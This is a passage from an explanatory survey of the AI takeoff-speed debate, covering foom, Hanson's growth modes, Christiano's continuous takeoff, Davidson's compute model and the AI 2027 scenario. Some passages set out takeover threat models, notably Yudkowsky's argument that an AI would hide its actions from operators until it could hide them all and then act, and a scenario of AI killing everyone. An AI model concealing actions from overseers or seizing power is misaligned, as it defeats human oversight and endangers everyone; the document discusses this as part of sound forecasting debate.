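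Foom may have attracted people because it gave a handful of theorists a hugely important role. A commenter in 2008 came close to raising this point by asking whether one had to assume a foom to justify work on friendly AI. Another replied that it is rational to plan for the most dangerous situations one could still survive. On that view, someone could spend years preparing for a foom while thinking it fairly unlikely.

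A third reader saw a danger in planning this way. Suppose foom has a 90% chance of happening, and a strategy gives people a 1% chance of surviving it. If the strategy also makes the other 10% of cases deadly, when people would otherwise have survived them, it is a bad one, because it would save people in 0.9% of all cases and could kill them in 10%.

The lack of any general AI to study probably helped too, although this is conjecture. In his Halloween talk Legg pointed to MC-AIXI, a learning program with no built-in knowledge of good play. It could learn noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and Pac-Man, and its developers were starting to teach it draughts. Nobody could use these results to estimate how quickly AI would approach human ability. Legg said in 2011 that researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it. People discussing the speed of takeoff had to argue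 from evolution, economic history or nuclear reactors, and a good writer could make any of these persuasive. But the same ignorance left just as much room for a slow takeoff, so it better explains why foom was hard to rule out than why anyone preferred it.

The argument was also easy to retell. Häggström had often explained the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky's 1996 sum of ever-shorter doublings. He came to think this was a mistake, because an intelligent newcomer can easily find objections to the sum and then conclude that the whole idea fails. Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing than Hanson on most points, but admitted that both might be badly wrong.

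Finally, a community that forms around an idea tends to attract people who already like it. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, remarked after looking at LessWrong that such blogs mainly reach "the already converted". No one knows how much of foom's popularity came from this self-selection.

### The doubters

Yudkowsky's readers argued with him from the start. In the comments on "Hard Takeoff", a reader called luzr predicted that an AI's working code would be fairly short and that people would already have optimized it well. The mind would consist of a vast number of learned "coefficients and connections", and the AI might be no better at reorganizing these than people are at rewiring their brains. Today's large language models fit this description quite well. luzr accepted that an AI might still build a better successor, and doubted only that it could improve itself directly.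 luzr also complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to sit in a cellar and think, when in luzr's view new knowledge has to come from experiments.

Someone else pointed out that people had already been using AI for fifty years, that machines were better than humans in many areas, and that people with computers were far more capable than people without them. On this view, machine intelligence would never arrive "suddenly", and anyone timing a takeoff should count from a much earlier date.

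People inside the institute disagreed as well. Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who was its director of research for part of this period, doubted that an AI could go from human level to superhuman in five minutes. He thought about five years was reasonable, and called this a "semi-hard" takeoff. It would be a moderate takeoff under Bostrom's later classification.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest professional society, looked into the question in 2008 and 2009. Its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. They modelled their meeting on the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA.

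*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report, described the panel's overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. A LessWrong member who came across the report could find no justification from the panel for this position. Selman later recalled, in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. The panel's scepticism covered intelligence explosions of any length, so it counts against a two-year takeoff as much as a one-day takeoff.

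Soon afterwards, Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who wrote under the name XiXiDu, began interviewing researchers by email about the speed of takeoff. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the interviews to between 2011 and 2013. Kruel asked, among other things, how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, days or five years. In the early version of the question, the AI ran at human speed and had a fast Internet connection.

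| Person | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford University | 5% within hours, 50% within days, 90% within five years |
| Richard Loosemore, Wells College | Near certainty, unless the builders used "dumb techniques" |
| Abram Demski, University of Southern California | Very near zero for all three without more processing power; 1%, 5% and 90% with it |
| Eray Ozkural, computer scientist | 10% for thinking a thousand times as fast as a person within five years |
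| Shane Legg, AI researcher | Could be very fast, could be impossible |
| Kevin Korb, Monash University | About 0% for an AI copied from recordings of a brain; otherwise hard to guess |
| Laurent Orseau, AGI researcher | Relatively slow progress, with no sudden explosion |
| Michael Littman, computer scientist | "Essentially zero" |
| Monica Anderson, founder of an AI company | 0.00% |
| Peter Bentley, University College London | "It won't happen" |

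We cannot estimate from these answers what share of experts believed in foom. About three dozen people took part, and Kruel had no fixed method for choosing them. He wrote to well-known researchers, people he found through search terms and anyone LessWrong readers suggested, and some never replied.

The respondents also understood the question differently. Nilsson gave the most striking figures, but he counted machines as superhuman if they could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, a much lower bar than Yudkowsky had in mind. Nilsson also put the chance of human extinction from badly made AI in this century at 0.01%, so he evidently did not think a fast takeoff had to end in disaster. William Uther, an Australian AI researcher, took "human level" literally and replied that he'd had an Internet connection for years and wasn't superhuman yet.

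The most useful answers explain what the speed would depend on. Demski thought that an AI would keep gaining a lot of knowledge, but that limited processing power would soon hold it back and rewriting its own code would not help with this. He gave the five-year case almost no chance, or 90% if the AI could copy itself or obtain more hardware. Even then, he put the chance of it happening within days at only 5%.

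J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a book on machine ethics, thought the answer depended on the date. He thought that in 1970 all the computers in the world might barely have been able to run one human-level program, which could not have become superhuman quickly. By 2050, with cheap computing and the necessary algorithms freely available, he thought the same step would probably be trivial. The hardware overhang is the main issue in both answers, and both people thought a rapid rise was possible in the right conditions.

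Many outsiders objected specifically to the timescale of hours or weeks. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant said that fast takeoff was the claim that had done most to make the institute look like a group of cranks. Another replied that the problem was Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours", and that there was nothing crankish about a human-level AI becoming superhuman within two years.

### How the idea lost its hold

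Foom faded slowly, while concern about AI was growing. Selman wrote that about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the risks, mainly because machines were at last starting to perceive the world. This was the first success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. This success made powerful AI seem closer, but deep learning did not look much like a brain in a box in a basement.

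The fast scenario remained standard material for some time. Alexander's 2016 introduction, *Superintelligence FAQ*, described both a takeoff of "only days or weeks" and a moderate one lasting years. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Paul Christiano argued for a slower, more continuous path and noted that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed. By about 2020, many of them had become more sceptical of the older arguments. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of safety researchers considered the old scenario either extraordinarily unlikely or already disproved, and that some found it funny that anyone had believed it.

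The way AI developed explains this change well. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many learned values as its predecessor, GPT-2. Training a model of that size takes a large and expensive computer, which rules out building one in a basement. Its makers also train smaller, weaker versions first, so outsiders can see progress coming and measure it.

Legg's scenario went wrong at the same point. He was right about the hardware. The first exaflop supercomputer, Frontier, began running in Tennessee in 2022, and by then many groups were also working on general systems. But the scenario required an almost human-level program that already worked on a desktop and could then move to a machine a thousand times as powerful. Companies instead used the largest computers they could afford from the beginning, so they had no such jump to make. Byrnes, who still expects something like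 foom, also traced the disagreement to this. He wrote that most of his colleagues expect language models to lead all the way to superintelligence, and picture a few giant firms with huge data centres building it.

Deep learning was probably not the only cause. Many people with less gloomy views entered the field in the late 2010s, which would have changed the balance of opinion even if no one had changed their mind. People who did change their minds often credited Christiano, whose case drew heavily on the history of earlier technologies. Much of that history was already available in 2008, when Hanson used it to make a similar argument.

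## Robin Hanson's view: growth spread across the whole economy

Hanson also expected machine intelligence to change the world very fast, and thought the world economy might double every month, or even every week, once it arrived. But he expected firms, workers and investors all over the world to speed up together as they traded with and copied one another, whereas Yudkowsky expected one AI project to outgrow everyone else put together.

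Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who previously spent nine years as a computer researcher. In the posts that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, he wrote that he relied mainly on ideas from the study of economic growth because researchers had already tried them on many different cases. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that nobody had tested this way.

### Growth modes

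Hanson divided history into growth modes, in each of which the economy doubles at a fairly steady pace until a rare innovation starts a much faster mode, with little warning. The table gives rounded figures from his 2008 article "Economics of the Singularity". For foragers, he used human population growth as a measure of the economy.

| Mode | Began about | Economy doubles every | Speedup over the mode before |
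|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 280 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 60 times |
| Next mode, as Hanson forecast it | Probably within a century | Week to a month | 180 to 780 times |

If the next growth mode brought a speedup like the last two, the doubling time would fall from fifteen years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own range is a little faster than these rounded figures suggest. He expected the change from one mode to the next to take a few years at most. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he added that the change would be even more sudden if it resembled the start of farming.

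The growth Hanson forecast is as fast as a two-year foom. An economy that doubled every month would double twenty-four times in two years, and one that doubled every week would do so in less than six months. But economic output is different from intelligence, and Hanson did not claim that such growth would continue for years without reaching a limit.

The forecast rests on very little data, since the table contains only two past speedups. Hanson gave a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky, whose own method gave no figure, objected that Hanson's method leaves out causes. He could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so if the next big invention were a set of drugs that each add five IQ points, but he expected growth far faster than a doubling a month if it were an AI that rewrites itself. He therefore thought it made no sense to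 give the same figure for both. Hanson answered that he had made his estimate without knowing which invention would come next. That is a fair defence, but it also means that the estimate is of little use once we know the invention is AI.

### Emulations that speed up everyone

Hanson thought whole brain emulation would probably start the next growth mode. In 2008 he expected emulation to arrive in two to six decades, before anyone could write a human-level AI by hand. He described what might happen in "Emulations Go Foom", where he called the emulations "bots".

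Hardly anyone would pay a trillion dollars for a 1% chance of making the first brain emulation. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. The first success would attract enormous investment to its rivals, so Hanson could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then work on making emulations cheaper. A few insights would bring large savings, but most of the savings would come from many small improvements.

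Some project would start selling emulations when they cost less than skilled workers. Customers and regulators might take months or years to accept them. Then fast emulations would design better chips, which would run emulations even faster, and the whole economy would grow faster. The winners might make trillions of dollars, and the leading country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson thought they would still need everyone else.

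Some readers doubted that emulation would matter. The Econlib post argued that a brain depends on the experiences of its body, so an emulator that had not lived through someone's practice could not direct that person's body to catch a baseball. This objection is weak if the copy is detailed enough to include what the brain had learned. Another reader, commenting on Overcoming Bias, expected emulations to have almost no economic value because engineered AIs would take the jobs first. That has happened so far. By 2025, language models were doing skilled office work and nobody had emulated a human brain.

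Carl Shulman accepted Hanson's starting point and argued that it led to a local takeoff anyway. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", he let s stand for the researcher-years that a project has spent on improving its emulations, h for its hardware, and e for the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. As the project learns more, e rises, so

ds/dt = h × e(s).

Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project needs more computers instead of more staff. A government could give it a large part of the country's server farms and increase its workforce from thousands to millions. In this equation, multiplying the hardware by 1,000 makes every improvement arrive 1,000 times as fast, whatever the exact form of e, so ten years of progress would take less than four days.

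This is one of the better arguments for a takeoff lasting days, and it doesn't require an AI to discover anything deep about intelligence. But it works only if a thousand researchers can do in one day what one researcher does in a thousand days. Yudkowsky himself wrote that ten thousand researchers working for a year could not match a hundred working for a hundred years. The project could avoid this problem by running the same researchers 1,000 times as fast, if its computers could run them that fast.

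Hanson thought Shulman had made an economic mistake. A firm that uses its own emulations gives up the rent that customers would have paid for them, so they aren't cheaper for the firm than for anyone else. Having money also doesn't make a firm better at finding new ways to make more. Shulman replied that only the first project would know how to build cheap emulations, and that selling them would risk giving the secret away. While it kept the secret, each dollar it spent on research would achieve far more than a rival's.

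Whether growth is shared therefore depends largely on how long secrets last compared with how fast the economy grows. Shulman pointed out that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and Hanson granted that the leader could be about a year ahead. A year's lead means little when the economy doubles every fifteen years, but if a project doubles its abilities every month, that lead amounts to twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. Hanson's forecast of very fast growth thus makes his forecast of shared growth harder to defend, unless copying also speeds up.

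Yudkowsky took this to an extreme in "Total Nano Domination". He imagined a world that already has molecular factories and very fast computers, where one team gets working emulated researchers a day before its rivals. Running at 10,000 times human speed, the emulations would do more than a year of work in the first hour. If they used that time to make themselves ten times faster, they would do more than a decade of work in the second hour, so a one-day lead could be decisive.

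Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, because he thought someone would build a dangerous AI first. He also accepted that the lead would give no special advantage if emulations arrived while computers could run them only at a hundredth of human speed. James Miller, an economist who also wrote for the debate, thought the first emulation might well be disappointing because it was also slow, perhaps needing ten seconds to do one second of human thinking on hardware worth billions of dollars. A takeoff within a day therefore needs a large hardware overhang in Hanson's scenario, as in Yudkowsky's.

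Shulman also worried that a project could copy a few carefully chosen people millions of times, and that the copies would share its aims. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since even twins fight and ideological movements split. Shulman answered that the project could regularly restore them from saved versions before they drifted apart.

### Why good tools did not take over

Hanson chose Douglas Engelbart's team as a real example of a small group whose tools improved one another. Engelbart published his plan in 1962, and six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video calls. Few people have ever understood a major technology so early. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having become extraordinarily productive, even at making better tools.

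Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. To work well, a tool needs thousands of small ideas as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to succeed where Engelbart failed.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change the human brain, and that Engelbart probably misjudged how much they would help. If writers spend a tenth as much effort struggling with the typewriter as Engelbart supposed, the gain from a better tool is 2% rather than the expected 20%. The rest of the world also had perhaps a thousand times as many people working on computers as Engelbart's group did. A set of tools could outpace them only if it was itself a mind that could take over more and more of the thinking.

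This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it doesn't settle what an AI could do. It does imply that an AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world only if it stopped depending on outsiders, first for ideas and then for chips, factories and electricity.

Hanson had long thought that futurists underestimate how much the parts of an economy depend on one another. His 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky" gave examples of imagined self-sufficiency, such as space colonies that make everything they need and factories that can build anything on their own. He suggested that people keep imagining small self-sufficient groups because humans evolved in small tribes. Real economies have instead become more interdependent. When he posted extracts during the debate, Yudkowsky agreed that factories would probably be automated gradually. But he thought there would still be a huge incentive to remove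 the last humans, because a process cannot run at machine speed while it waits for a person.

### Content against architecture

The deepest disagreement was about what makes a mind capable. Hanson used "architecture" for a system's most important and least separable features, and "content" for its many small parts, including what it knows. If ability comes mostly from architecture, one team might discover the right design and leap ahead. But a project that depends mostly on content has to gather it piece by piece, and can get much of it from others.

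Hanson thought content mattered more than architecture. He admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's staff typed common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He argued that if someone replaced its English words with random symbols, hardly anything would remain that showed an understanding of the real world. He wrote that intelligence was about being able to learn many things, and that this ability came mostly from architecture and deep insights.

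Hanson asked how many such insights there were. Twenty, each making a system twice as effective, would make it about a million times as effective. He thought this was "nowhere near enough" to take over the world, and he saw no evidence in AI research of a long run of such discoveries. In February 2010 he compared the idea to a theory of cities. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because millions of details make people want to be there. Nobody expects a genius to find a formula for cities, build a perfect one and rule the world from it. He argued that minds, like cities, have too many interlocking parts for anyone to redesign them all at once.

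The comparison works well for a mind that people have pieced together by hand, but less well if a simple learning method can fill in the details, as evolution and childhood do for a human brain. Hanson conceded that babies have a good architecture and learn from raw data. But he thought they had also evolved to look for certain things, and that adults then taught them a great deal.

Hanson also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that differently built AIs could hardly share what they had learned. He replied that new technologies usually start in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few standards. He argued that companies selling products would have plenty of reason to make their programs compatible, even though researchers at AI conferences had little.

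Hanson used the same idea to explain history. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not learn human inventions. The first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary argument set before human civilisation, in which a sceptic says that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The sceptic is badly wrong because a small difference in brains turned out to matter enormously. Both men could explain the past, but they disagreed about whether the leading AI project's lead over its rivals would be like that of early farmers over their neighbours or that of humans over chimpanzees.

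### Hanson after 2008

Hanson kept to this position. After the live debate in 2011, he wrote that the main question was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking would be. In a 2014 post called "I Still Don't Get Foom", a response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he accepted that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, and that they might greatly and unevenly speed up economic growth. But he could not believe that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources would go from weaker than a single person to stronger than everyone in weeks.

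Hanson turned the emulation scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. A reviewer for Econlib (2016), who admired Hanson's other work, granted that brain emulation would be possible but found the reasoning from there not very rigorous. Hanson also prepared a plan, hosted by Open Philanthropy, for a three-year study of a future with many competing actors in which AI comes from a fairly steady build-up of software tools. This suggests that he did not think his case against foom depended on emulations. In his March 2023 post "AI Risk, Again", published a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he still thought that foom required too many unlikely things to happen together.

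Yudkowsky has not conceded either. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI as general as a human is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. Hanson could agree with much of that, since a quick rise would not have to be local. Several companies might reach superintelligence at about the same time.

### Local or shared? The record in 2025 and 2026

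Events have so far favoured Hanson on the question of who gets ahead. A few companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models, and none of them has left the others far behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind.

The spread of reasoning models is a good test, because it involved a real insight. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering, but did not publish the method in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek ended OpenAI's lead about four months later, in January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also explained how it had trained R1.

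DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models from two other families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The smaller models became much better at reasoning. Their training examples were ordinary text, so the transfer didn't require understanding how either model worked inside. Yudkowsky had thought that passing learned abilities between differently built AIs would be very difficult. Most leading language models use variations of the same basic design, the transformer, as Hanson's argument about standards would suggest.

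The cost of AI is further evidence for Hanson. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States over four years. A project on this scale depends on chip makers, power companies, builders and investors, so outsiders have many chances to notice, copy or stop what the company is doing.

But high costs also keep most competitors out. Hanson pictured a large community of developers, whereas only a handful of companies can afford to train the strongest models. In 2008, a reader warned him that information technology favours whoever comes first, and that a company can keep a program secret by running it only on its own servers. The leading companies keep their best models secret this way, which has slowed their rivals but not stopped them.

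The strongest recent case of a local lead involves hacking. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an article marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its model Mythos. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, an effort to head off a computer security crisis. For a time, one company had an ability that could have given it power over many others, apparently without having set out to build it. This is close to what Yudkowsky feared. But Anthropic did not outgrow the world, and by July OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies' systems as well. Those agents may not have been as skilled as Mythos, but serious hacking ability was no longer confined to one company.

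Hanson's record on content and architecture is more mixed. He said in 2008 that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models do this by training on an enormous amount of human writing, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need little data. But Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that people could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Modern AI has come much closer to that approach than to Cyc, whose builders typed in its knowledge fact by fact.

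Yudkowsky was also closer to the truth about generality. He doubted that there would be many narrow AIs, each as sensible as a person in one job and useless in every other. That would be like an economy able to make toasters but not light bulbs. A single language model can now write programs, discuss medicine and translate poetry.

Hanson's growth forecast has not yet been tested. The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025, a pace at which it doubles roughly every 23 years. None of the evidence about copying comes from a time when AI could do AI research entirely without people, and Yudkowsky expected the great local jump only after that point. Companies have been able to catch up with a rival when progress took months, but they might not manage it if the same progress took days.

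### Human organisations as the limit

Some researchers agree with Hanson that AI will spread widely but expect it to change the world much more slowly than he does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, and expect it to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will.

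Medicine is their main example. AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and his colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

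Kapoor and colleagues also take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, so the result applies to the agents of 2026 and not to all future AI.

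Hanson also expected regulators and customers to cause delays, but only for months or years. After that, emulations would do most of the work and build their own sped-up organisations, and even cities. In an economy that doubles every month, a five-year drug trial would last sixty doublings, and anyone who found a way around it would have an immense advantage. Hanson's forecast depends on machines being able to run most of the economy without waiting for the human-run institutions on which Kapoor and his colleagues base their view.

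## The view that takeoff is continuous and lasts years

Paul Christiano took Hanson's side in 2018, while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He expected AI to remake the world within a few years, but thought that at every step people would already be using AI almost as good as the next version. His argument did not depend on brain emulations or slow-moving institutions. People usually call this view "slow takeoff", but "continuous takeoff" is a better name, because the claim is about the order of events, and the events could still follow one another very quickly.

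### Christiano's test

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling.

World output would have to grow by 19% a year to double in four years. The industrial economy in Hanson's table doubled every fifteen years, which is growth of less than 5% a year. A takeoff that passes the test therefore includes faster growth than the world economy has ever had, followed by growth of 100% a year.

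Past growth mostly fits the pattern, including during the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for cases where it doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Farming spread during this period, which is one of Hanson's two changes of growth mode. History therefore gives less reason to expect gradual change from rare, very large transitions than from ordinary inventions. The figures for such early dates are also rough.

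Christiano argued that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a machine first, because it is easier to build. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the economy and the balance of military power. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that would only transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

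He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. By the time the last people leave the research process, they should be contributing only a little, so their departure should not suddenly speed up progress. This argument directly answers Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff", which put the real foom at the point where an AI no longer needs human ideas.

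Nearly everyone can accept that a weaker version of a superintelligent AI will exist first. The argument depends much more on whether that version will be worth using on a large scale, and whether it will arrive years or only days earlier. Christiano was not certain of either, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

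### Yudkowsky's replies

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat, then argued with Christiano for two hours. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

He thought a weak system could have nearly all the parts of a strong one and hardly any of its effect. He wrote that someone looking for a nearly critical uranium pile before the first critical one could find it one hour earlier. In the year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. An AI's circumstances can also have a threshold, even if its abilities improve without one. It has good reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators, and good reason to act once it can hide them all.

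Regulation could keep AI progress from showing up in economic output figures. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it, so designing it in an hour would hardly help. He also imagined a company whose technology could produce a true self-driving car, but ended the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

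He also denied that a continuous process has to be gentle, again citing the threshold in a nuclear chain reaction. Scott Alexander gave a simpler illustration in his account of the dispute, using an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its growth from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the same tripling from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

Yudkowsky's last objection was to Christiano's assumption that investors would already have put so much money into the path to AGI that no cheap discoveries would be left for one team to make. Yudkowsky thought the winning design might lie outside the main focus of a trillion-dollar industry, where someone could spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He admitted that the path might instead run through the most heavily funded research, but found this harder to imagine.

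### Christiano's answers

Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and he questioned why this would happen only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. He guessed that doubling its impact would take around a year at that point. Progress would speed up from there, and AI might double the speed of the whole field, then double it again six months later and again three months after that.

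If the first doubling takes a year and each later one half as long, the total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

Christiano's continuous takeoff can end as abruptly as a foom, because the last doublings take hours or less, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation. The two men disagreed about whether slower doublings would come first, in public and with many companies taking part.

Christiano also argued against a one-day takeoff. If some prototype could foom in a day, he wrote, then years before, an earlier system could have foomed in a month, and "that would have been the one to foom". This argument fails if self-improvement has a sharp threshold, because a system just below the threshold wouldn't foom at all. But a system that has only just crossed a threshold usually grows slowly, so a one-day takeoff would require developers to go well past the threshold in a single step. Yudkowsky described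 such a step, in which an excited team gives a promising system ten times as much computing power.

Christiano accepted that he could be wrong in particular circumstances. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then suddenly changed their minds. His view would also move towards Yudkowsky's if annual spending on research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He similarly attributed the sudden success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had previously set the records.

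Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky's most confident predictions concerned the very end. They later agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the years before the end, Christiano expected bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and eventually hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on automating AI research. Yudkowsky said he would not have been very surprised if coding AI had stagnated for five years or taken a massive leap in two.

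So far, AI progress has looked more like what Christiano predicted. Coding assistants improved through many versions, companies are spending on the scale he described, and by late 2026 AI was speeding up AI research but had not taken it over. But Yudkowsky was right that AI might have little effect on output figures. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would count in Christiano's favour. The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025.

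### How smooth progress can fail the test

The four-year test measures something narrower than continuity. Suppose that AI simply adds its output to everyone else's, that the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, and that AI's output multiplies by the same factor, g, every year. World output is then

Y = 1.03ᵗ + a × gᵗ,

where t is the time in years and a is AI's output at the start, as a share of all other output. This curve has no jumps at all. Whether it passes the test depends on g.

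| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output as a share of other output, when the first doubling year begins | World output over the previous four years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | Multiplies by 3.1 | Passes |
| 3 | 97% | Multiplies by 2.2 | Passes |
| 4 | 49% | Multiplies by 1.7 | Fails |
| 10 | 12% | Multiplies by 1.3 | Fails |

The world would fail Christiano's test if AI's contribution to output grew more than about 3.2-fold a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Revenue is not the same as added output, and no company has ever kept up such growth for so long. But if AI's contribution did grow 4.1-fold a year, the world would fail the test even though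 the growth was smooth.

The test can also be passed for the wrong reason. Yudkowsky imagined a fairly crude AI that doubles world output in four years by persuading voters to open their borders and allow more housing, and a foom could still follow. Measuring what AI can do is a better way to judge how long takeoff lasts than waiting for the economic statistics.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the length of a continuous takeoff. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) summarised a long draft report. In his model, about three years pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

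The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Better algorithms have the same effect as adding chips. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of work, including tasks in software and chip research. This adds to the research effort, which raises effective compute further. But each gain in efficiency takes more research than the last, which counteracts this feedback.

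How long the takeoff lasts depends heavily on how much more effective compute the hardest tasks need than the easiest fifth. Davidson's central guess was 10,000 times as much. To close that gap in three years, effective compute has to grow about 22-fold a year on average. At the same average rate, a gap of 10 times would take only nine months, and a gap of a million times would take four and a half years. AI could go from performing 20% of tasks to all of them in one day only if the hardest tasks needed less than 1% more effective compute than the easiest fifth. A believer in foom could answer that a new insight, which the model does not include, would break the trend.

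Nobody had measured the gap, so the three-year estimate was an informed guess, though it came with a detailed mechanism. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* let readers enter their own guesses. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared the result to Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but which is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

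Davidson's model is now mainly of historical interest. With his original settings it predicted AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed. With newer data, according to the AI Futures Project, it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model also estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparison with the human brain, whereas forecasters can now extrapolate from how AI systems perform on real tasks and how much they speed up the people who build them.

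### A two-year takeoff, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events and found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, a little under two years. Newer data has raised the estimated pace, and in the group's latest forecasts, the takeoff begins earlier.

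At the start, AI helps human researchers without replacing them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI itself accounted for a speedup of 1.7 times. At that pace, a company makes about twenty months of ordinary progress in a year. That speedup is already close to the doubling of research speed that Christiano used as a marker in 2021.

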